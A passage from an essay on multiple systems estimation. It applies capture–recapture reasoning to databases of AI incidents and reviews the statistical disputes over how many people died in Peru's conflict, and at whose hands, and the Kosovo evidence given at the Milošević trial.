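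The method tends to underestimate the total when some cases are harder to record than others. Farcomeni presents this as an answer to people who suspect statisticians of exaggerating, and it is a good one, but it does not cover every kind of error. If analysts fail to match two records of the same victim, they count one case on two lists as two cases on one list each, which raises the estimate. Underestimating each party's total also does not make the estimate of its share cautious. If the method misses 10% of one side's killings and 40% of the other's, it overstates the first side's share.

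The method depends on overlaps between lists, and sometimes there are too few for any model to help. The Colombian project that Amado and colleagues describe did not estimate unrecorded victims of forced displacement, because almost every recorded victim was on one list and too few were also on another. If one list has 100,000 names, another has 100, and they share one name, the two-list formula gives ten million victims. If they share four, it gives 2.5 million. A long main list does not prevent such swings. Displacement was also the violation with the most missing data on perpetrators, so analysts could not fill in those gaps with much confidence either.

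Researchers can estimate unrecorded deaths even when they have only one database. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) used records from the UN migration agency's Missing Migrants Project, whose staff note where they heard about each incident. Zens and Sigman sorted those sources into four groups (international organisations, governments, charities and news media) and treated each group as a list. The database held 1,562 deadly incidents from 2014 to 2025, with 25,712 people dead or missing. Using a latent-class model, Zens and Sigman estimated that there had been between 2,170 and 2,952 incidents and between 31,922 and 41,413 deaths.

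They had to estimate both the number of missing incidents and the number of deaths in each. Incidents with more deaths were more likely to be recorded, so it would have been wrong to assume that the missing ones were of average size. The record covered an estimated 53–72% of incidents but 62–81% of deaths. An AI database probably has a similar bias, since a fault that harms thousands of people is more newsworthy than one that harms a single customer.

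Zens and Sigman's model allows for some dependence between their lists, which may arise when news reports repeat government press releases. It is harder to model the effect of passing all the information through one team, which may have stopped looking for sources once it had enough to confirm an incident. A blank under "news media" could mean that no newspaper covered the sinking or that nobody wrote the newspaper's name down. Zens and Sigman therefore describe their result as an estimate of what the Missing Migrants Project failed to document.

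### The missing count for AI incidents

To apply the two-list formula to AI incidents, a researcher needs to know how many incidents two databases have in common. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published that number for any pair of the three main databases, although several studies have combined these databases.

Allmendinger and colleagues come closest. Their merged list has 2,872 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository, and 6,129 that were only in the OECD monitor. They do not say how many of the 2,872 the OECD monitor also covered. If that number is *x*, and we treat the AIID and AIAAIC together as one list and the OECD monitor as the other, the estimated total is 2,872 × (6,129 + *x*) / *x*.

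| Incidents in the OECD monitor and at least one other database (*x*) | Estimated total | Estimated number in none of the databases |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 38,077 | 29,076 |
| 1,500 | 14,607 | 5,606 |
| 2,500 | 9,913 | 912 |

All three values of *x* are invented, but the true value should be easy to extract from the merged data.

Other studies discard the overlap or leave it uncounted. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children after removing duplicates. They list each incident under a single database (1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID), so the figures do not show how many appeared in more than one. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, analysed 9,705 entries from the same three sources without removing duplicates across databases. That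 is reasonable for classifying responses to incidents, which was their purpose, but 9,705 is therefore the number of entries rather than the number of separate events.

The closest thing to a published overlap figure comes from May, Krüger and Leich (2024), who downloaded four databases in January 2024 for *SoK* and observed that most of what was in the AIID and two smaller collections was also in AIAAIC. AIAAIC then had 1,294 entries and the AIID 632. If "most" meant 80%, the two-list formula would put the total at 1,294 / 0.8, or about 1,600, which is hard to believe as a count of all AI incidents worldwide. The OECD monitor has since contributed thousands that neither database had, although some of those are more recent. The high overlap more likely shows that the AIID and AIAAIC draw on the same sources.

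### Whether the assumptions hold for AI databases

New AI incidents happen every day, so the population is not closed, but a researcher could restrict the analysis to one past year. They would have to wait for late records. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when a harm began and the date on its database record, the record's date was later by a median of 117 days, and by more than 485 days in a quarter of cases. The databases also date incidents differently. The AIID gives the date of the incident, while the OECD monitor uses the date of the news report, so the two could place a fraud from December 2024 in different years, which would remove it from the overlap.

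Matching is harder than in most casualty work because many AI incidents have no named victim. Allmendinger and colleagues keep doubtful records separate, which makes the overlap too small and would inflate an estimate of the total. If cautious matching missed a quarter of Actor A's 64 shared cases, A's estimate would rise from 600 to 800. Duplicates within one list, such as those caused by the OECD monitor's four-day window, have a similar effect. Mengesha and colleagues note that the monitor's software creates entries for articles about general trends, and that the AIID sometimes covers a cluster of related events in one entry. There may therefore be no single correct match.

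The databases also define their subject differently. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), AIAAIC accepts incidents and controversies related to AI, while the AIID accepts harms and near harms that AI systems cause. A public row over a company's plans may therefore qualify for AIAAIC but not for the AIID. The same paper reports 905 incidents in AIAAIC in May 2024, although May and colleagues had found 1,294 entries four months earlier, possibly because their figure included controversies. Cases that only one list accepts make that list longer without adding to the overlap, so they push the estimate up. Researchers could avoid this by analysing only events that every database should accept, such as physical injuries.

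Independence is the most doubtful assumption. All three databases rely mainly on news reports, and Mengesha and colleagues think that the AIID and the OECD monitor probably share many sources. Some records may also have been copied from one database to another. Allmendinger and colleagues could join some records because they carried the same AIID number, which suggests that people working on one database sometimes consult another.

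Suppose that 1,000 harms occur and journalists report 100 of them. Two databases then each pick up half of the reported harms, independently of each other. Each has 50 cases, and they share 25. The two-list formula gives 50 × 50 / 25 = 100, which is the number of harms that journalists reported. It says nothing about the other 900. In symbols, if the press reports a proportion *r* of all harms and the databases pick up proportions *c*₁ and *c*₂ of those, then:

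(*Nrc*₁ × *Nrc*₂) / (*Nrc*₁*c*₂) = *Nr*

Multiple systems estimation using these databases could correct for bias that arises after publication, such as volunteers submitting more stories about the companies they follow, but not for bias in what the press covers. A company's estimated share would therefore be its share of reported harms. If journalists cover 40% of a famous company's harms and 5% of an obscure one's, the estimate would overstate the famous company's share relative to the obscure one's. Adding the third database would not help, because it also depends on the press.

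This makes the assumption of equal capture probabilities less of a problem than it first appears, but only for the narrower question of how many published stories the databases missed. A researcher could make separate estimates for large technology companies, smaller firms and anonymous fraudsters, much as casualty researchers do for different armed groups. The smaller strata would soon have too few incidents recorded in more than one database. In the study of incidents involving children, for example, only 47 of the 1,331 incidents came from the AIID.

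Estimates based on overlaps between lists also assume that every case had some chance of being listed, and stratification cannot correct for cases that had none. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues consider this assumption fairly safe for conflicts, because people can hardly die or disappear without anyone noticing. But some AI harms may go unnoticed, such as a hiring program's wrongful rejections. The estimates would leave these out, and they may make up most of the harm that some systems do.

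*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) searched 17 kinds of source for incidents involving AI agents, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. The paper concluded that the duplicates could not show how many events had gone undisclosed, because the sources overlapped and were not random samples. Multiple systems estimation does not require random samples, and casualty lists never are. The overlap is a more serious objection, since security researchers, vendors and journalists often publicise the same discovery.

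### Lists that do not come from the news

A better estimate would need at least one list whose compilers do not learn of incidents from the press. Road crashes are a promising place to start because manufacturers must report certain crashes involving automated driving to the US road safety regulator. Mengesha and colleagues treat such filings as the strongest kind of evidence about harm. Researchers could match the filings with crashes in the AIID to calculate the share of each manufacturer's reported crashes that the database had recorded. If it had recorded 60% of one company's reported crashes and 20% of another's, that would be direct evidence of uneven coverage, even without an estimate of the total. Journalists also read the regulator's filings, so researchers would have to exclude stories that began there.

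For chatbots, complaints to consumer agencies could serve the same purpose if they identified the product. Researchers could also copy Zens and Sigman's approach and sort the AIID's sources into news reports, court filings, academic papers and social media posts, but the database's collection methods would limit what they could learn. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom submit articles they happen to read. An incident with no court filing in its record may still have led to a lawsuit whose filings nobody submitted.

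## The dispute over who killed more people in Peru

The conflict in Peru began in May 1980, when the Shining Path, a small Maoist party, burned election materials in the Andean town of Chuschi, and lasted until 2000. A Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which the government set up in 2001, collected 16,886 testimonies about killings and other abuses. It also obtained five other lists of victims, from the national ombudsman's office, the Red Cross and three Peruvian human rights organisations. A government ministry later published a seventh list. The table shows that the perpetrator with the most recorded deaths differs from list to list. The figures come from *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019). The remaining deaths on each list had other or unknown perpetrators.

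| List | Deaths | Shining Path | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth commission | 17,596 | 51.3% | 34.4% |
| Ombudsman's office | 3,965 | 5.0% | 91.3% |
| COMISEDH (human rights group) | 3,172 | 2.5% | 92.5% |
| CNDDHH (human rights coalition) | 2,092 | 5.3% | 89.1% |
| CEDAP (covers one district) | 962 | 30.6% | 69.0% |
| Red Cross | 405 | 6.7% | 16.0% |
| Ministry survey (published by 2006) | 20,468 | 60.8% | 29.8% |

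These lists can disagree this sharply even if every record is true. COMISEDH collected cases of forced disappearance, and most of the state's recorded victims had disappeared, whereas the Shining Path usually left its victims' bodies behind. *How many Peruvians have died?* (Ball, Asher and colleagues, 2003), written by statisticians who worked for the commission, adds that human rights groups concentrated on the state because it had signed treaties obliging it to respect human rights. The commission, by contrast, had to investigate every side.

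In *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts' Casualties* (2012), the economist Silvio Rendon also points to the witnesses, suggesting that families of the Shining Path's victims had a reason to approach the commission because it offered to listen to them for the first time. Families who had already reported a killing by soldiers to another organisation and had not got justice may have been less willing to report it again.

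### A total obtained by subtraction

Ball and colleagues matched the six lists then available and found 24,692 different victims. They estimated that 69,280 people had died, with a 95% interval of 61,007 to 77,552. Earlier figures had ranged from about 23,000 to 35,000.

| Responsible party | Recorded deaths | Estimated deaths | 95% interval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shining Path | 9,243 | 31,331 | 24,823–37,840 | 46% |
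| State | 11,564 | 20,458 | 17,023–23,893 | 30% |
| Others, including unidentified | 3,885 | 15,967 | 11,858–20,076 | 24% |

The state was responsible for more of the recorded deaths, but the Shining Path was responsible for more of the estimated deaths. The ranking also varied by region. In Ayacucho, the worst-affected department, the difference was not statistically significant, and in Lima and neighbouring Callao the state killed significantly more people.

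For their multiple systems estimate, the statisticians pooled the four smallest lists into one, which left three lists, and divided the country into 59 regions. This worked for the state's victims, but 95% of the Shining Path's recorded victims were only on the commission's list, so most regions had too little overlap between the lists for a direct estimate.

Ball and colleagues therefore estimated the Shining Path's killings as a residual. In each region they estimated the two parties' killings together, estimated the state's alone, and subtracted:

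*N*(Shining Path) = *N*(state and Shining Path together) − *N*(state)

A rough national calculation from their published counts shows the effect of the subtraction. It uses the commission's list as one list, combines all the others into a second, and does not divide the data by region.

| | State | Shining Path | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the commission's list | 6,253 | 8,955 | 15,208 |
| On at least one other list | 7,676 | 475 | 8,151 |
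| On both | 2,365 | 187 | 2,552 |
| Two-list estimate | 20,295 | 22,747 | 48,574 |

Subtracting the state's 20,295 killings from the combined estimate of 48,574 leaves 28,279 for the Shining Path, fairly close to the published 31,331. But the state killed 93% of the victims who appear on both the commission's list and another list, so its victims largely determine the combined estimate. The commission had recorded 31% of the state's victims who were on another list. The subtraction in effect assumes that the commission also recorded about 31% of the Shining Path's victims, so that each one it recorded represents roughly three people killed.

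The Shining Path's total would be about 18,000, less than the state's, if the commission had recorded half of the group's victims, and about 45,000 if it had recorded a fifth. The six lists could not show which share was right. The direct estimate of 22,747 depends on only 187 matches, and almost 60% of the Shining Path's victims on the other lists came from two districts, according to *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021).

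Ball and colleagues had some outside support for their total. They compared the 1981 and 1993 censuses and found that Ayacucho had lost more people than the 26,259 deaths they had estimated there. But a census cannot show whether all the missing people had died, or who killed those who had.

### Rendon's estimate of 28,000

Rendon estimated in a 2012 paper that about 28,000 people were killed, 60% of them by the state and 40% by the Shining Path. The paper explains the difference from the commission's figure in three steps.

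| Method | Total deaths |
|---|---|
| The commission's estimates for the three groups, added together | 68,000 |
| Leave out the group of other and unidentified perpetrators | 52,000 |
| Replace subtraction with direct estimates where possible | 32,000 |
| Use a model with a different treatment of dependence between lists | 28,000 |

His first change concerns the label "others". Only 486 of the deaths in this group had a known perpetrator, such as the Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement, a smaller guerrilla force. The state or the Shining Path probably caused most of the rest. The report by Ball and colleagues also listed paramilitaries and village self-defence groups under "others". Critics objected that the state had sponsored these groups, and the commission later said that its calculations had counted them with the state.

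Rendon was right that the group of killings with no identified perpetrator included some by the two main parties, but he was probably wrong that including this group counted deaths twice. An estimate based on killings labelled "Shining Path" covers only those whose perpetrator somebody could identify. The killings with no identified perpetrator are additional deaths, so leaving them out makes the total too low. Including them as a separate group can give a reasonable total but understates how many people each main party killed.

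The second change, which accounts for about 20,000 deaths, addresses the real weakness of the subtraction. Rendon proves that when a party's victims appear on only one list, subtraction always gives that party a larger share of the estimated deaths than of the recorded ones. That alone does not show that the estimate is too high. If human rights groups overlooked the Shining Path's victims, its share of the recorded deaths is too low, and its share of the estimated deaths should be larger.

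His reasoning about witnesses is a better argument that the Shining Path's total was overestimated. If families who had already reported killings by the state avoided the commission, then 31% understates how well the commission covered killings in general. Applying that figure to the Shining Path, whose victims' families had mostly not testified before, would overstate how many people it killed.

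But Rendon's alternative is biased in the opposite direction. Of the 9,075 Shining Path killings he used, 5,319 were in regions where the lists overlapped too little to estimate how many deaths were missing. For those regions he used the recorded count, as though nobody had been missed. He could make estimates for the state in far more places, so his 60–40 split compares an estimate for the state with something close to a minimum for the Shining Path.

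Rendon's third change replaced the log-linear models with one based on a three-way normal distribution, in which the chances of appearing on different lists can be correlated. He showed that the commission's models allowed for some dependence but still amounted to assuming independence between two lists or groups of lists. His model lowered the state's total from about 20,500 to 16,500. His objection to the precision of the commission's figure is reasonable, but the change accounts for only about 4,000 of the 40,000 deaths in dispute.

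Rendon had estimated about 28,000 victims, about 11,000 of them killed by the Shining Path. The ministry's survey later showed that his totals were too low. With its records added, the lists contain 34,962 different victims, including 17,687 recorded as killed by the Shining Path.

### Which counts the two sides compared

In 2019 Rendon published a new analysis of the 2003 lists, which estimated about 48,000 deaths and held the state responsible for the majority. He used multiple imputation where the perpetrator's identity was missing, made direct estimates for the Shining Path in nine of the 59 regions, and extrapolated from those nine to the other 50.

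Manrique-Vallier and Ball, who had both worked on the 2003 estimate, replied in the same journal. Ball's *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC* summarises their objections, which were that Rendon's estimates were lower than the number of killings already documented, that his nine regions were unrepresentative, and that his method performed worse than the commission's in tests. Rendon contested the reply in a rejoinder.

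Rendon's best-known figure for the Shining Path, 18,341, includes a share of the deaths with no named perpetrator, while the 17,687 killings on record do not. Comparing the two directly can make the first objection look mistaken, because Rendon's figure is higher. HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* gives figures for the comparison both with and without the deaths that have no named perpetrator.

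| Treatment of unlabelled deaths | Rendon's estimate for the Shining Path | Recorded deaths, with the ministry's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 15,089 | 17,687 |
| Assigned by imputation | 18,341 | 19,636 |

Both of Rendon's estimates are below the corresponding count, so the objection is correct. The first row is the stronger evidence because its count does not depend on a model for assigning perpetrators. In the second row, the count of 19,636 falls inside Rendon's 95% interval of 15,637 to 21,045, so a total between the count and the upper limit is possible in principle, but only if the lists had recorded at least 93% of the Shining Path's victims.

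Both comparisons depend on matching the lists correctly. The ministry's digital archive had been lost, so Manrique-Vallier and Ball had to extract the names from scanned documents and match them to the commission's confidential records. If they missed some matches, those victims would be counted twice and the combined count would be too high. HRDAG calculated that Rendon's estimate of 15,089 would be possible only if at least 6,689 of the Shining Path's victims were on both the 2003 lists and the ministry's. The researchers found 4,091, and an error that large is unlikely. The comparison with imputed labels is less secure, because about 30% more matches would bring the count down to his estimate.

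HRDAG also applied the two-list formula to the imputed data. Of the Shining Path's recorded victims, 6,294 were only in the 2003 lists, 9,002 were only in the ministry's survey, and 4,340 were in both. This gives an estimate of 6,294 × 9,002 / 4,340 = 13,055 unrecorded victims and a total of 32,691. HRDAG warns that the formula's assumptions did not hold, so this is only a rough guide. Still, the true total could be near 18,000 only if being on one list made a victim much less likely to be on the other.

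The other objections vary in strength. The one about unrepresentative regions is convincing. A region qualified for direct estimation only if several organisations had recorded the Shining Path's killings there, so the lists probably covered its victims better there than elsewhere. Extrapolating from such regions would make the national total too low. In five of the nine regions, even the direct estimate was lower than the later recorded count (Manrique-Vallier and Ball, 2020, *Supplemental Materials to “Reality and risk”*). The commission's estimate was never below that count.

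Manrique-Vallier and Ball tested both methods on simulated data with different true totals, measuring each method's average squared error. In three of the nine regions, Rendon's method did worse at every total that the later records had not ruled out. In six, it did worse whenever the true total was more than 30% above the recorded count. However, the simulations fixed the state's total at the commission's estimate and assumed no three-way dependence between lists. They also covered only the regions where both methods could be used, so they provide little evidence of how subtraction performed in the other 50.

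### A new estimate with seven lists

The better test was to estimate the Shining Path's killings without subtraction. The ministry's survey made this possible because it recorded 8,352 victims of the Shining Path who were not on the earlier lists and 4,090 who were. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues kept all seven lists separate and made the estimate with a latent-class model.

They also stopped treating "unknown" as a kind of perpetrator. Within each region, the model estimated the number of unrecorded deaths and, at the same time, assigned unlabelled deaths to the state, the Shining Path or another group based on the combination of lists on which a victim appeared. Someone found only on COMISEDH's list, for example, was probably a victim of the state, because almost all the labelled victims on that list were. The model assumes that labels are missing at random among victims with the same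 combination of lists.

A Bayesian model also starts from a *prior*, an assumption that the data then modify. The researchers used two priors for the chance that a list records a given victim. The "diffuse" prior treats all chances from 0 to 100% as equally likely in most regions. The "conservative" prior, which they recommend, gives more weight to higher chances and so implies fewer unrecorded deaths.

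| Responsible party | Conservative prior | Share | Diffuse prior | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shining Path | 33,736 (32,879–34,707) | 58% | 34,267 (33,048–36,095) | 52% |
| State | 22,331 (21,223–25,357) | 38% | 29,391 (25,114–38,400) | 45% |
| Others | 2,099 (1,892–2,362) | 4% | 2,232 (1,802–2,618) | 3% |
| Total | 58,234 (56,741–61,289) | | 65,958 (61,462–75,387) | |

The probability that the Shining Path killed more people than the state is almost 100% with the conservative prior and 89.7% with the diffuse prior.

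The estimate for the state is much less stable than the one for the Shining Path. Changing the prior adds about 7,000 deaths to the state's total but only about 500 to the Shining Path's. In an earlier trial that did not divide the country into regions, the state's total was 33,840. Dividing it into 12 regions lowered the state's total to 17,621, while the Shining Path's stayed at about 30,000. The state's total therefore depends heavily on how well the model accounts for regional differences.

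The researchers risked choosing regions that produced the answer they expected, especially as all three had worked on the 2003 estimate. To guard against this, two of them ran the calculations and kept the results from the third, who used knowledge of the conflict to decide how to subdivide the regions. Log-linear models gave higher totals for the state in a few regions, mostly in Ayacucho, but many of those models fitted the data badly.

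### What changed the answer

The data, the model and the treatment of unlabelled deaths all changed at once, but some intermediate results help to separate their effects. The next table shows the Shining Path's share of the deaths attributed to the two main parties, excluding other and unidentified perpetrators.

| Source of the figures | Shining Path's share |
|---|---|
| Recorded deaths on the 2003 lists | 44% |
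| Commission's 2003 estimate | 60% |
| Rendon's 2012 estimate | 40% |
| Recorded deaths on all seven lists | 58% |
| Seven-list estimate, unlabelled deaths kept separate | 62% |
| Seven-list estimate, unlabelled deaths assigned (conservative prior) | 60% |
| Seven-list estimate, unlabelled deaths assigned (diffuse prior) | 54% |

The new data mattered most, because one extra list raised the Shining Path's share of recorded deaths from 44% to 58%, before any estimate of unrecorded deaths. The list also made it possible to estimate the deaths caused by the Shining Path directly. With unlabelled deaths kept separate and the country divided into 26 regions, the estimate was 29,791, close to the 31,331 the commission obtained by subtraction. The commission's assumption about coverage could not be tested in 2003, but it seems to have been roughly right.

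Assigning the unlabelled deaths changed the ranking less. It reduced the "others" category from 24% of the total to about 4% and added around 4,000 deaths to each main party, which matters for an account of what each side did. Rendon's criticism has prevailed on this point, and Manrique-Vallier and Ball agree with him that a missing perpetrator should be treated as missing data, not as a separate category.

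The choice of model mattered far more when researchers had only the 2003 lists. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* reanalysed those lists with machine learning, using each victim's age, sex and location to account for differences in coverage. The estimated total was 68,874 (interval 58,543 to 79,204), almost the same as the commission's. But the state's estimate was higher than the Shining Path's, the reverse of the commission's result, although both analyses were sound. The estimate for unidentified perpetrators was higher than either, so attributing those deaths could have changed the order. The state was responsible for more disappearances and the Shining Path for more killings.

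With the seventh list, the Shining Path accounts for more recorded deaths than the state, regardless of who was responsible for the unlabelled ones. Even if the state were responsible for all 3,216 of them, its count would rise only to 16,117, still below the Shining Path's 17,687. Which side killed more people is less certain when unrecorded deaths are included, because the estimate for the state is unstable. The ministry and the commission were both official bodies, and relatives of people killed by soldiers may have avoided both. If so, all the estimates of the state's killings could be too low. The lists from human rights groups reduce this problem but may not remove it.

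All the estimates also assume that the recorded perpetrators are correct. The commission accepted testimony without requiring documents, and Rendon reports that its staff could infer an unnamed perpetrator from the context and the armed groups' usual behaviour. Such inferences may often be right, but they make expected patterns look stronger. The ministry's survey provides a partial check, and it would be useful to publish how often the survey and the commission recorded the same perpetrator for the same victim.

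### Sources and roles in AI incident records

The mix of sources in an AI incident database can similarly affect which role looks most responsible. A security researcher who finds a fault in a language model will usually name its developer. A customer who complains to a consumer agency will name the business that ran the chatbot, and may not know who built it. Suppose that 90% of researchers' reports name a developer as at fault, compared with 20% of customers' complaints. In a database with 800 researchers' reports and 200 complaints, developers would be named as at fault in 76% of entries. With 200 researchers' reports and 800 complaints, the figure would be 34%.

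Before publishing a share for each role, researchers should therefore calculate it separately for each type of source. If the results differ as much as COMISEDH's and the commission's did, the combined share mainly reflects how many entries came from each type of source. A more elaborate model may not solve the problem, as the conflicting analyses of the 2003 lists show. Researchers would do better to add a source whose compilers look for the role that the others tend to miss, such as technical investigations that trace upstream suppliers.

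Researchers should be especially wary of using subtraction to estimate how many incidents a rarely recorded role caused. If upstream suppliers appeared on only one list, a researcher could estimate the incidents caused by suppliers and developers together and then subtract those caused by developers. The researcher would be assuming that the list covered suppliers and developers equally well, although suppliers are usually harder to identify.

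AI records do have one advantage over the Peruvian ones, because two reports that name different parties for the same incident can both be correct. In Peru, when two lists named different parties for the same killing, at least one was usually wrong or incomplete. But a researcher's report may correctly name a chatbot's developer while a customer's complaint about the same incident correctly names its deployer. Matching the two reports would prevent double counting and produce a merged record showing that both parties were involved.

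## Testing rival explanations in court: Kosovo and the Milošević trial

The estimates for Colombia and Peru relied on records that named a perpetrator, or on models that filled in the missing names. Without using perpetrators' names, researchers who studied the 1999 war in Kosovo worked out when and where people had died or fled, and compared that pattern with what each armed party was doing at the time.

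Kosovo was then a province of Serbia, within Yugoslavia, and most of its people were ethnic Albanians. Yugoslav forces were fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), an Albanian guerrilla group, when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March. By the time the war ended in June, hundreds of thousands of Albanians had left. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) accused Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president during the war, of deportation and murder. He blamed NATO and the KLA.

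Ball, Betts and colleagues (2002), in *Killings and Refugee Flow in Kosovo, March–June 1999*, a report for the tribunal, compared three explanations:

- The KLA ordered people to leave, or its battles with Yugoslav forces drove them out.
- NATO's bombs killed people and frightened others away, or provoked local Yugoslav authorities into killing and expelling them.
- Yugoslav forces carried out a systematic campaign of killing and expulsion.

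The second explanation covers killings that Yugoslavs committed and NATO only provoked. The test therefore concerned what set off the violence, not necessarily who committed it.

### When and where people died and fled

Albanian guards at Morina, a border post on the road from the city of Prizren, recorded each group's crossing date, home address and size. The study's lead author, Patrick Ball, collected about 690 pages of these records from the damaged post. He estimated that more than half of the Albanians who left Kosovo had passed through Morina. The researchers used surveys of refugees to estimate departure dates from the crossing dates. Slightly more than half of the people who crossed on any given day had left home that day.

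The data on killings came from interviews by three organisations and from exhumation records. After removing duplicates, the researchers had the names of 4,400 victims. They used multiple systems estimation to estimate a total of 10,356, with a 95% interval of 9,002 to 12,122. The interval does not include uncertainty about which model to use, and two of the four models the researchers had shortlisted gave totals above 20,000. Two outside studies estimated about 9,600 deaths and, for a longer period, about 12,000, which supports the lower figure. The comparison depended more on the timing of the deaths than on their number.

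Killings and departures rose and fell together in three waves. At the height of the first, in late March and early April, about 52,000 people left home in two days. Departures then fell to about 6,000 around 7 April, rose to 16,000 in the middle of the month and fell again to about 1,000 around 24 April. A smaller wave followed in early May. Killings almost stopped during both lulls. In the south and west, most killings and departures came in the first wave, while the north and east also had a large second wave.

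Ball and colleagues concluded that killing and flight probably had a common cause, because many unrelated local events would not have produced such a pattern. They also checked whether witnesses' mistakes about dates could have created the waves. The waves remained when they moved the reported dates of death as far earlier and later as seemed plausible.

### Comparing the waves with NATO and KLA activity

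A cause must come before its effect. For each of Kosovo's 29 municipalities, the researchers found the two-day period with the most reported killings and the one with the most departures. They then checked for recorded KLA activity or NATO air strikes there during each of these periods or the one before it. KLA activity meant a battle with Yugoslav forces or an attack that harmed Serbs.

| When the activity took place | KLA, compared with killings | KLA, compared with flight | NATO, compared with killings | NATO, compared with flight |
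|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the peak or just before it | 11 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Only after the peak, or never | 12 | 11 | 20 | 13 |
| Earlier (inconclusive) | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The municipal counts are strong evidence against NATO strikes as the cause of the killings, because in 20 of the 29 municipalities the worst killing was over before the first recorded strike, or there was no strike. The evidence against KLA activity as the cause is much weaker. That activity came too late to explain the killings in 12 municipalities but at the right time in 11. If the inconclusive cases are included, KLA activity had begun by the peak of the killings in 17 municipalities, and NATO strikes had begun by the peak of flight in 16. According to the ICTY transcript for 13 March 2002, Ball accepted that the KLA figures on their own only tended to reject that explanation.

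The researchers therefore added a regression, a model that predicts one quantity from others. They divided Kosovo into four regions and predicted the number of killings in each region and period:

*killings* = *a* + *b*₁ × *battles* + *b*₂ × *Serb casualties* + *b*₃ × *air strikes* + (the same three terms for the previous period) + *residual*

Here *a* is a constant for each region, and the *b*s measure how strongly each kind of activity is associated with killings. The residual is the part of the killings that the model does not predict. If NATO and the KLA had caused the killings, the residuals would have stayed close to zero, but they rose and fell almost exactly as the killings did.

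The result for flight was less clear. Each additional KLA battle predicted about 2,138 more departures from the region in the next two days, and the relationship was most visible in the north and east. But Yugoslav forces fought in those battles too, so the model cannot show which side people were running from.

Both tests depend on the records of military activity. If a strike is missing from the records, a municipality can wrongly appear to have had none before its peak, which makes NATO look less responsible. The researchers took their data on air strikes entirely from the Yugoslav press and government. Ball had telephoned the US Department of Defense twice without getting an answer, and he also thought the Yugoslav sources gave the fairest test because Yugoslav officials were the ones blaming NATO. That is a good reason to use them, but a government at war may not publicise every strike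 on its own army.

### The Easter ceasefire

The researchers had no data on the movements of Yugoslav troops, so they could not test the third explanation in the same way. Their main evidence for it came from a single event, the ceasefire for Orthodox Easter that the Yugoslav government announced on the evening of 6 April. Killings and departures fell sharply the next day and stayed low for several days. Ball testified that recorded KLA activity and NATO strikes doubled or tripled over the same days.

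This is better evidence than the table because violence against civilians fell when one party's activity fell, even though the activity of the other two rose. However, Ball testified that the Kosovo side of the border closed after the ceasefire began. The closure may explain part of the fall in departures, which the researchers calculated from border crossings. It does not explain the fall in killings, whose dates came from other sources. The study's main text also identifies no ceasefire or similar event that would explain the second lull, in late April.

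Ball and colleagues rejected the first two explanations, but said only that the evidence was "consistent with" the third. Ball told Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that statistics are a discipline of disproof. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doing a Number on Violators*, he testified that neither NATO nor the KLA could have been responsible. In court he had made the weaker claim that KLA activity was not a plausible cause of more than a small fraction of the killings.

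### Milošević's cross-examination

Milošević represented himself and questioned Ball on 13 and 14 March 2002. He spent much of the second day suggesting that Albanian officials had forged the border records (ICTY, 2002). This was one of his weaker arguments, because international observers had counted the refugees at the same crossing and their figures largely agreed with the guards'.

Milošević also quoted a speech at a hackers' conference in which Ball had welcomed his extradition. Ball replied that any competent statistician could take the same data and reach the same conclusions. That answer was fair only to the extent that others could get the data. Ball had put the migration data online, but the original border forms were confidential. The prosecutors held the sources for 45% of the KLA data and offered to show them to experts, with some details removed if necessary.

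Milošević's better questions challenged the choice of explanations. He suggested that people had fled from the war as a whole, and that nobody could reduce a war to three hypotheses. Ball agreed that there might be other causes, but pointed to the ceasefire. If war in general had driven people out, he argued, they should have kept leaving while NATO and the KLA stepped up their attacks. His argument is convincing for the second week of April, but it depends on a few days out of nearly three months.

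Milošević then asked about KLA threats, propaganda and leaflets telling Albanians to leave. The researchers had not tested these directly, but Ball thought they were unlikely to have caused the departures, because propaganda would not produce killings at the same times and places. This is reasonable for leaflets but less so for threats, because Milošević claimed that the KLA had also killed Albanians to enforce discipline, and the study's measures of KLA activity covered only battles and attacks on Serbs.

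His most effective use of numbers was a comparison of the three waves:

| | To 6 April | 7–23 April | From 24 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO targets hit, according to Milošević | 541 (59%) | 241 (26%) | 142 (15%) |
| Refugees | 236,000 (61%) | 83,000 (22%) | 67,000 (17%) |

The percentages are weak evidence that the bombing caused the flight, because any two quantities that start high and then decline will match fairly well over three long periods. Ball replied that a causal argument needs a close match in time and place, which his team had looked for and not found. He accepted the refugee figures as roughly right but did not recognise the number of targets, and thought the bombing figures he knew were much smaller. Milošević said he had taken the number from maps in Ball's own earlier report. The discrepancy matters because a comparison over two-day periods depends on an accurate list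 of strikes.

Judge O-Gon Kwon also asked about people who fled because NATO had bombed the next municipality, whom the table would miss. Ball said the regression dealt with this by using larger regions, which is true except near the regions' borders.

Kwon also asked about the nine municipalities where NATO strikes had come just before or during the peak of flight. He asked whether NATO was the main cause there if all nine were among the 13 in the indictment. Ball said no. The sun also rises before every peak of refugee flight without causing it, he said, but it could be ruled out as a cause if it had not risen for four days beforehand. At the prosecutors' request, he had applied the same method to killings and flight, and the two coincided in 69% or 83% of municipalities, depending on which peak he started from. He warned the court not to treat even those figures as proof that the killings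 had caused the flight.

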